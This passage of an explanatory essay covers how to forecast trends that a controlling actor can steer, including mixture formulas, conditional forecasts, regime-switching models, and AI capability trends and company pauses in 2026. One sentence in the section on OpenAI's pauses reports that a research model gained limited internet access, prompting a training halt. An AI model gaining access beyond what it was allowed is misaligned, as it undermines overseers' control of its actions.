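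AI forecasters are exposed to this kind of deception because they get most of their evidence from text, and the controlling actor can write some of it. If ten news sites repeat a company's press release, the ten articles a search returns amount to one piece of evidence. Averaging several runs doesn't help when they all use the same misleading statement. Personas have a similar weakness. Helm and Dassori built theirs entirely from official public sources, so these personas can reproduce what an official is willing to say in public, but not a plan the official is hiding.

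Forecasters can also go wrong by reacting to news when the actor has given no signal. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a case where superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the Fed after prominent news, because the Fed had signalled nothing, and they turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI forecaster anchored to market prices can't do the same, since its forecast moves whenever the market does. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The objection also applies only to systems that follow the market closely, and a developer could test it by withholding market prices and checking whether the forecasts still move.

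## Putting the trend and the actor's choice into one forecast

A forecaster who has some idea of what a controlling actor will do still has to turn it into a forecast of the outcome. The usual way is to estimate how likely the outcome is under each choice open to the actor, and to weight each estimate by the probability of that choice:

P(outcome) = Σ P(choice) × P(outcome given that choice)

The formula is exact if the choices cover every possibility and don't overlap.

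Suppose the question is whether the lithium company will produce more than 150 next year. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the board will go on raising its target, in which case output has a 90% chance of exceeding 150. If the board stops, the chance falls to 10%. The combined forecast is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Someone who extrapolates assumes the next increase will happen and forecasts 0.9. A forecast worsens the expected Brier score by the square of its distance from the true probability. If the estimates above are right, that probability is 0.74, so extrapolating worsens the expected score by (0.9 − 0.74)² ≈ 0.026.

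But the 20% chance of a stop may be wrong. If the true chance is 2%, the right forecast is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884. Measured against that value, the forecast of 0.74 has a squared error of 0.021 and extrapolation has one of only 0.0003, so the forecaster who considered the board does much worse than the one who ignored it.

More generally, if the forecaster puts the chance of a stop at *s* and the true chance is *t*, the squared error in the forecast probability is 0.64(*s* − *t*)² for the combined forecast and 0.64*t*² for extrapolation. Modelling the board's intentions therefore improves the forecast only if *s* is less than twice *t*. An estimate of 20%, for example, improves the forecast if the true chance is above 10% and makes it worse if the true chance is lower.

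Such errors are easy to make when the record is short. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 20% after three years without a stop and 2% after 48. The rule uses only the number of years, so a forecaster who knows how often similar boards have stopped should usually start from that rate instead.

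### The case for extrapolating anyway

Past data already include the effects of steering. If the board has stopped in 20% of the years in a long record, output has passed the threshold in about 74% of them, and a forecaster can get the right answer by counting. Knowing about the board then helps only if the forecaster can tell the risky years from the safe ones. Suppose the chance of a stop is 5% in half the years and 35% in the other half. The right forecasts are then 86% and 62%, and using them instead of a constant 74% lowers the average squared error by 0.12² = 0.014.

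Turning points are also rare, so a forecaster who looks for them has many chances to raise a false alarm, as the simulated Federal Reserve officials did.

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* describes the record of economic models as "littered with forecast failures", with naive methods often doing better. The models usually start to fail when the normal level of a series shifts. Suppose a mine's output has averaged 100 for years, and a model has learned that output makes up half of any shortfall within a year. A fire then permanently reduces output to 80. The model forecasts 90 for every year after the fire, which is 10 too high, until someone re-estimates it. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, misses by 20 in the year of the fire and is right from then on.

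Clements and Hendry, in *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, show that causal models need not forecast best after such a shift. Models with no causal content do better at short horizons when the test period includes the shift's aftermath. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, describe a country whose national product at first depends only on the exchange rate and then, without the forecaster knowing, only on the interest rate. Predicting no change in national product can give less biased forecasts than a model that includes the correct cause.

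*SynForecast* (2026) shows that the effect of a sudden shift in level on a forecast depends on how the method uses past data. It compares pairs of artificial monthly series that are identical except that one has such a shift. A method that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier was unaffected unless the shift came in the last year of data. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier shifts, but its forecasts were much worse when the shift fell within those months.

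Simple methods cope well with a break only after it has happened. Hendry and Mizon point out that no method is robust to an unexpected break that occurs after the forecast. For example, a persistence forecast made in November doesn't account for the board's vote in December.

People may also see intention where there is none. A forecaster might credit the agriculture ministry when wheat yields recover after a hailstorm. Even when the intentions are real, people often misread them, as Green and Armstrong found in *Role Thinking*. In Green's comparison of methods on eight conflicts, even game theorists, who are experts in strategy, did no better than students using unaided judgment.

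### Models that allow for a change of regime

Economists have built statistical versions of the mixture formula, called regime-switching models. In these models, a series moves between a few regimes, such as fast and slow growth, and economists estimate the chance of a switch from past data.

The results are mixed. *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) shows that even forecasts from the true model can have larger squared errors than a forecast of no change, often because the forecaster misjudges which regime comes next. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) attributes much of the poor record to testing in calm periods, when a model without regimes is hard to beat. It also reports that forecasts improve dramatically when they allow for uncertainty about the regime.

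That second finding supports weighting each possibility by its probability over treating one as certain. If the board has a 60% chance of stopping, the weighted forecast is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A forecaster who treats the stop as certain says 0.1, which adds 0.32² ≈ 0.10 to the expected squared error.

Ang and Bekaert, in *Regime Switches in Interest Rates*, found that regime-switching models forecast American, German and British interest rates better than single-regime models. Central banks have a lot of control over these rates, so the result is mildly encouraging for forecasting trends that powerful actors can steer. But Ang and Bekaert inferred the regimes from interest rates, not from central bankers' intentions.

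### Horizon, stakes and scores at turning points

*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) is perhaps the most direct test of whether to ask what drives a trend before extrapolating it. It classifies data series by the direction in which known influences push them. A firm's efforts to sell more, for example, are a "growth" force. Companies that run down excess stock, or raise pay when too many staff leave, exert an "opposing" force, which pushes against the trend, whether up or down. The paper's rule is to predict no change when a trend runs against these forces, rather than extrapolate it.

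The trend ran against the forces in 20 of the 126 annual series Armstrong and Collopy took from a forecasting competition. Ignoring the trend in those series reduced the typical error from 8.3% to 6.8% one year ahead, and from 19.9% to 11.9% six years ahead. On four other sets of data, the rule reduced errors by about 17% at short range and 43% at long range. Nearly three-quarters of the short-range forecasts in these four sets were of US Navy personnel numbers, and they assumed that every one of those trends ran against the forces. However, the rule also helped in each of the other three sets.

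They also used the forces to decide how to combine several extrapolations. Where the forces were clear, this reduced the typical six-year error from 14.3% to 12.3%. Where they were unclear, the error rose from 13.0% to 13.9%, though this could be chance. As in the lithium example, good information about what drives a trend improves the forecast, but poor information may make it worse.

The gains are larger at long range partly because the chance of a change accumulates. If the board has a 2% chance of stopping in any year, and a stop is permanent, the chance that it stops within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%. With the same 90% and 10% figures for output, the right ten-year forecast is about 0.75. Extrapolating 0.9 instead raises the expected squared error by 0.021, compared with 0.0003 for a one-year forecast.

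The Brier score also doesn't account for what people do with a forecast. Suppose a battery maker will lose $10 million if the mine's output doesn't exceed 150, and can buy a backup supply contract for $1.5 million. The contract is worth buying if the chance of a shortfall is above 15%, which is the case when the chance that the board stops is above about 6%. If the board has a 20% chance of stopping, going without the contract costs the battery maker $1.1 million more on average than buying it. If the chance is 2%, buying the contract wastes $0.34 million on average. The battery maker might reasonably pay for research on the directors that would barely change a forecaster's average score.

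Separate scores for the years when the actor continues and the years when it stops make the trade-off visible. These are the expected Brier scores in the lithium example:

| Forecast | Board continues | Board stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (extrapolation) | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.74 (mixture) | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (always expects a stop) | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The mixture scores slightly worse than extrapolation in ordinary years, but when the board stops, it gains nine times as much as it loses in an ordinary year. Scoring forecasters only on turning points would be misleading, because someone who predicted a stop every year would score best.

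### Adding a known change to a simple forecast

Sometimes the actor has already announced a change. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who sees a gloomy statistical forecast and responds with a major new policy. The statistical method takes no account of policy, so its forecast stays the same, and nobody would believe it. They suggest keeping the simple forecast and adding the effect of the policy:

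new forecast = simple forecast + (model's forecast with the policy − model's forecast without it)

An economic model may get the level of spending wrong but still be right about how much a tax cut changes it, because errors common to its forecasts with and without the cut cancel out. According to Hendry and Mizon, the estimated change is useful if it has the right sign and is no more than double the true effect. The same limit applied to the estimated chance of a stop.

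They tried this on British consumer spending from 1974 to 1976, using a model that failed because it left out inflation. They simulated a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5% and compared the average forecast errors, in per cent:

| | First four quarters | All eight quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple forecast | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| Economic model | −0.77 | −3.53 |
| Simple forecast plus modelled effect | −0.10 | −1.61 |

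The combination was clearly best over four quarters but slightly worse than the simple forecast over eight. The test used a single, artificial tax cut, and Hendry and Mizon present the result as proof that the method can work, not as a practical guide.

If a change is possible but not certain, a forecaster can weight its effect by its probability. With a 20% chance that the board holds output at 146 instead of raising it to 161, expected output is 161 − 0.2 × 15 = 158. The forecaster should also report 146 and 161, because output is more likely to be near one of those figures than near 158.

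### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast states what will happen if a named action is taken. It can be correct even when no ordinary forecast can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows this with a simplified example about Covid-19. A government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without distancing there always is one. If the forecast is 80%, the government acts and there are few infections. If it is 20%, the government does nothing and there are many, and every other ordinary forecast is wrong in the same way. A conditional forecast of few infections with distancing and many without it is correct.

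A forecaster can instead say that the chance of many infections is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The government chooses distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct.

This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. In symbols, with *A* for the action, *Y* for the outcome and do(*F*) for publishing the forecast *F*, the condition is

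P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*)

Once the action is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which things influence which can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if this condition holds.

The condition fails if frightened people stay at home whatever the government does. The forecaster could then make a separate forecast for each combination of government policy and public behaviour, but every added condition creates more cases to estimate. The examples also assume that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, but governments, for instance, often act on early hospital figures that also predict infections. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

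### Scoring the branch that never happens

Only one branch of a conditional forecast can come true. If the mining board raises its target every year, nobody can check the 10% figure for a stop, and ten years of accurate forecasts for the other branch are no evidence about it.

The difficulty is worse when the forecaster can sway the decision, as when the hospital withheld care because of a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest conditional forecasts for every way a decision-maker might respond, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

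One remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the board had a 5% chance of holding output, the score in a year with a hold would be multiplied by 20, so both branches would carry equal weight on average. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that this restores the incentive to be honest. Hudson objects that people can rarely commit to taking a bad option at random. A mining board is unlikely to set its output this way to help a forecaster. Hudson also objects that very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

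Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy for decisions that recur, such as medical treatments. It removes the reward for steering people towards predictable outcomes by estimating only how far the forecast was from the true probability. If the forecast is *f*, and a fraction *p* of *n* similar patients die, the estimated penalty is

(*p* − *f*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

The subtracted term allows for chance variation among the patients. If the forecast is 40% and 25 of 50 patients die, the penalty is 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005. The method needs at least two similar cases for each action that occurs, so it doesn't suit a single board vote. It also can't score the forecast for a treatment that no patient receives.

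### Seeing a choice and imposing it

An outcome's probability can depend on whether an actor makes a choice freely or is forced into it, because a free choice is evidence of what the actor knows or wants.

Suppose the mining company's directors privately know in one year out of five that demand is weakening. They hold output in 90% of those years and in 10% of the others. The price of lithium has an 80% chance of falling when demand is weakening and a 20% chance otherwise, and holding output lowers that chance by 10 percentage points in either case.

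| Chance that the price falls | Output held | Output raised |
|---|---|---|
| The board chooses freely | 52% | 22% |
| A regulator imposes the decision | 22% | 32% |

A hold makes a price fall less likely, but news that the directors chose one makes a fall look more likely, because it suggests they have seen weak demand. A trader who hears about the vote should therefore use the figures for a choice the directors made freely, as should anyone filling in the mixture formula. A regulator considering a cap on output needs the figures for a choice imposed on the directors.

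The online essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* criticises futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets, which refund all bets if the named action isn't taken. One of its examples is a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and what the order suggested about Trump's willingness to take other risks. An earlier essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argues on similar grounds that such markets can lead a society to the wrong decision.

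Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In another example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, organisers flip whichever of two coins has the higher contract price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader may pay more for B even though it is less likely to land heads, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. One commenter replied that this incentive exists only while the trader's own bids don't affect which coin the organisers flip.

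Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, had warned in 2013 that prices can be distorted when decision-makers know things traders don't. In his reply to the essay, he argued only that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of probability, and took no position on which kind decisions require.

Traders face a similar problem when they act on a forecast. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) observes that a signal that predicted returns in past data may stop working once people trade on it, because their trades move prices and change what others believe.

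### Other ways to respond

A forecaster who can't estimate the actor's intentions could express more uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no question means moving the forecast towards 50%. This might also produce 74%, but the forecaster would have no basis for changing it when news about the board arrived.

A forecast range for a quantity often needs to extend further in one direction than the other. Armstrong and Collopy (2001) examined 671 forecasts in which the trend ran against the causal forces acting on the quantity. In 81% of them, the outcome fell on the side of the forecast that the forces pushed toward, rising to 89% for forecasts six years ahead. Armstrong and Collopy suggest shifting the range in that direction. Similarly, if the main risk to lithium output is a vote to hold it at 146, a range of 151 to 171 should extend further down, but not necessarily further up.

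A forecaster can state who controls the outcome with little effort and without guessing at intentions. For example, a forecaster might write, "90% if the board raises its target again, 10% if it doesn't; the board votes in December." Readers who know the company better can then make their own estimate of how likely the board is to raise the target. But such a statement is harder to score than a single probability, and a forecaster could use it to avoid committing to one.

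Rewriting the question can reduce an actor's influence, as happened when Bitcoin contracts were settled on an average price. Shortening the deadline can also help. Boeken and colleagues cite forecasters in Germany and Poland who predicted Covid-19 cases only a short time ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect. But a short-range forecast doesn't help a hospital plan its winter staffing.

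Forecasters can also split the question into parts. A mining company's revenue, for example, is its output multiplied by the price, and the board controls the output but has little control over the price. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 annual series, such as airline revenues and car accidents, according to what drives them. The typical error fell by more than half for the nine series that wholly or partly met the paper's conditions for using the method, and hardly changed for the other three.

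Declining to publish makes sense only if publication could do harm. If a forecaster could honestly put the chance of a bank run at either 10% or 90%, because publishing either number would make it accurate, silence may be better than announcing 90%. But keeping a forecast of lithium output secret does nothing to stop the board from changing its mind, and it deprives battery makers of a warning. Depositors may also take silence as bad news if a well-known forecaster suddenly stops reporting on a bank.

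### A procedure

The following procedure synthesizes the evidence and arguments above. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and it isn't an established standard.

1. Read the question's exact terms, including the deadline, the official source and how the result is measured.
2. Write down a simple extrapolation before reading about anyone's motives.
3. Find out whether one person or organisation could change the result before the deadline. If not, keep the extrapolation unless there is ordinary evidence against it.
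4. Estimate the chance that the actor changes course. Start from how often similar actors have done so, and adjust mainly for evidence that is costly to fake, such as spending or binding contracts.
5. Forecast the outcome separately for each choice, allowing for what a free choice would reveal about the actor.
6. Combine the forecasts with the mixture formula, then repeat the calculation with half and double the estimated chance of a change. If the answer would alter someone's decision, look for better evidence about the actor.
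7. Consider whether publication could itself affect the result. If so, publish conditional forecasts where possible, and hold the forecast back only if publication is likely to do serious harm.
8. Publish the combined probability together with the forecast for each choice, the name of the controlling actor and the date of its next decision.
9. Afterwards, score the combined forecast against the simple extrapolation from step 2, with separate results for ordinary periods and turning points. If the adjustments for intent don't improve the scores or the decisions that people base on the forecasts, go back to extrapolating.

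## AI progress as a trend steered by a few companies

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The chip industry turned this observation, known as Moore's law, into a schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how the American semiconductor association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Firms, investors and governments could then plan research and spending around the same dates. The review quotes Moore's remark that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind unless it keeps to the trend.

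A forecaster in 1995 would have gained little from knowing this. Doubling every two years gives 32 times as many transistors after ten years. Intel's Pentium Pro had 5.5 million in 1995 and its Pentium D had 230 million in 2005, or 42 times as many, so extrapolation came fairly close. The roadmaps did give a reason to expect the industry to make up for a bad year, as the actor controlling series B does. They also pointed to possible problems, such as the rising cost of factories. But no single company's board could have ended the trend, because if Intel had given up, its customers would probably have bought from a rival that was still on schedule.

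The chip industry also couldn't schedule every improvement it wanted. Processors' clock speeds rose for decades along with their transistor counts, then stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. A forecaster who studied only the companies' intentions would have missed the stall.

### Two measures of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

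The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. If it had kept doubling at that rate after March 2025, it would have reached only 7 hours by November 2026.

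Extrapolating from a later starting point worked better. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she had raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to be speeding up. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought 24 was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

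The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, a gain that would take about four months at that rate.

### What companies can and can't choose

Such jumps depend partly on release dates. If a company finishes a model in June and releases it in November, a record of public models shows the progress in November. A company can therefore steer the published trend without changing what it can build. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

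Companies also choose how much to spend, when to start training and which skills to train. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration occurred mostly in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so models can learn by trial and error on a huge scale.

AI progress looks less impressive on tasks that are hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their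 own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios suggest that the steepest curves partly reflect what companies decided to work on, though they don't measure an error in the benchmarks, because office work and benchmark tasks differ in many ways.

A company's control over AI progress is limited by how much models improve with more computing power, or "compute", and by the supply of chips and electricity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. "Effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, so better algorithms account for a factor of about 2.5 a year.

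It isn't clear how much algorithmic progress would continue if spending stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress by looking for later models that match an earlier model's performance with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from growth in compute, because some algorithms help only at large scale.

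*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. Suppose capability equals compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving them further has no effect until someone buys more compute. The people who set spending plans would then also control much of the algorithmic progress.

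### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

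Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. If compute for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms eventually do too, at λ/β times that rate. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

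If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same training methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with similar slopes for both families, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this decisive.

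They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under that projection, AI can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. For example, suppose that each doubling takes 7 months for the first 21 months and 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives 7 months late (after 35 months instead of 28), and one seven doublings away arrives 28 months late (after 77 months instead of 49).

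Those dates are already obsolete. If time horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, models would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) around September 2027. Time horizons now grow about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025, so either compute is also growing twice as fast or the theory leaves something out.

One candidate is AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on new hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range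 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly examine these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if AI labour can make up for scarce compute, slower spending would delay progress by less than the rule predicts.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also models progress as less than proportional to compute. In its model of competing AI companies, the pace of progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. A company that halved its research compute would keep 71% of its pace, but this figure is only an illustration because the square root is an assumption.

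### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

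A forecaster who took the September essay seriously had good reason to expect a step like this, but predicting it correctly would hardly have changed a forecast of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

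The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which companies' research improves AI and better AI speeds up the research. Many of its inputs are uncertain, so the group runs it with a wide range of values and reports the median result. Anthropic's delay interrupts one training run but not the research. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned by then, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

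Interrupting the feedback loop has more effect. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If that continued throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI's ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland projects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

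The model behind these estimates had recently failed to predict a major development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance.

Published measurements are too imprecise to show whether the loss was the full six weeks or only three days. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, losing six weeks would leave the time horizon 23% lower than it would otherwise have been, and losing three days would leave it 2% lower. When METR measured a 12-hour time horizon early in 2026, its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

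OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the same year. Axios reported in August that the company was suspending some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. At 14 points a year, eleven days without any progress would mean a loss of about 0.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The pauses had no visible effect, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model would have arrived sooner without them.

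According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it saw no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But a steady rate doesn't imply steady effort, because a company may have to spend more each year to keep up the same pace as ideas get harder to find.

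Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its new model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment, both of which it chose. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders lack the data to decide between them.

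### Forecasts that are also plans and sales pitches

In his September essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Unlike most forecasters, he has some influence over the outcome, because he runs Anthropic, which is trying to make this happen. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, so optimism about AI can help it raise money. In the same essay, Amodei proposes slowing AI down. Readers have to distinguish his predictions from Anthropic's plans and from statements that might be meant to impress investors or lawmakers.

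Economists distinguish a central bank's Delphic statements, which are forecasts, from its Odyssean ones, which are commitments. In these terms, the prediction about diseases is Delphic, since Anthropic has promised nobody a cure. The 14-day wait is closer to a commitment, but Anthropic called it an experiment and could easily drop it. The pretraining delay is the most informative of the three because it had already begun when Amodei announced it.

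Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The essay also contained other news, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay itself.

Outside forecasters can influence the race too. The April 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues treats forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) as one of the influences on AI progress. An optimistic forecast can speed up progress by attracting money and researchers, while a pessimistic one can reduce investment. But a forecast of rapid progress can also alarm governments into regulating, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues don't estimate its size. Their main example is Moore's law, but AI companies have no shared roadmap like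 the chip industry's. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Lifland and colleagues' November forecast shows how reflexivity can work against a prediction. They expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They then use this forecast to argue for a pause. If governments or companies pause as a result, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast. A reader who wants an overall probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown, using the mixture formula. To take invented figures, if the probability is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. Sarma and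 colleagues similarly recommend forecasts that state how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic decisions.

### How much one company can hold back

One company's decision affects the frontier of AI differently from how it affects total spending. If one of the four companies whose spending plans appeared earlier cuts its budget, the total falls even if the other three keep theirs the same. But the frontier is wherever the leading company is at the time. Suppose three companies are due to reach some capability on days 300, 305 and 340. If the leader stops all work for 42 days, the second company gets there first, on day 305, and the capability arrives only five days late. If the second company stops instead, there is no delay. The capability arrives 42 days late only if all three stop.

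A company can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra lasted eight days at most. A company may have a longer lead in models it hasn't released, but outsiders can't see that.

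Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about wider deliberation (statement quoted from The Deep View by Downes, 2026, in his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Employees of these companies have an interest in saying that their companies can't stop by themselves, but the close scores support this claim.

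A single company can, however, speed up progress on its own, as Anthropic did when it raised the record by five points in November. A surprise from one company is therefore more likely to push the frontier above its trend than below it. A large surprise below the trend probably requires several companies to slow down together.

The leading companies could agree to slow AI progress. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September proposal within a day. Such support is easy to give, and according to the employees' statement, the world still lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Governments have more power. Parekh also writes that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Taking a model off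 the market doesn't stop research, but a government could restrict training as well. A forecaster looking for a turning point in AI progress would therefore probably learn more from a bill in Congress or a shortage of chips than from one company's training schedule.
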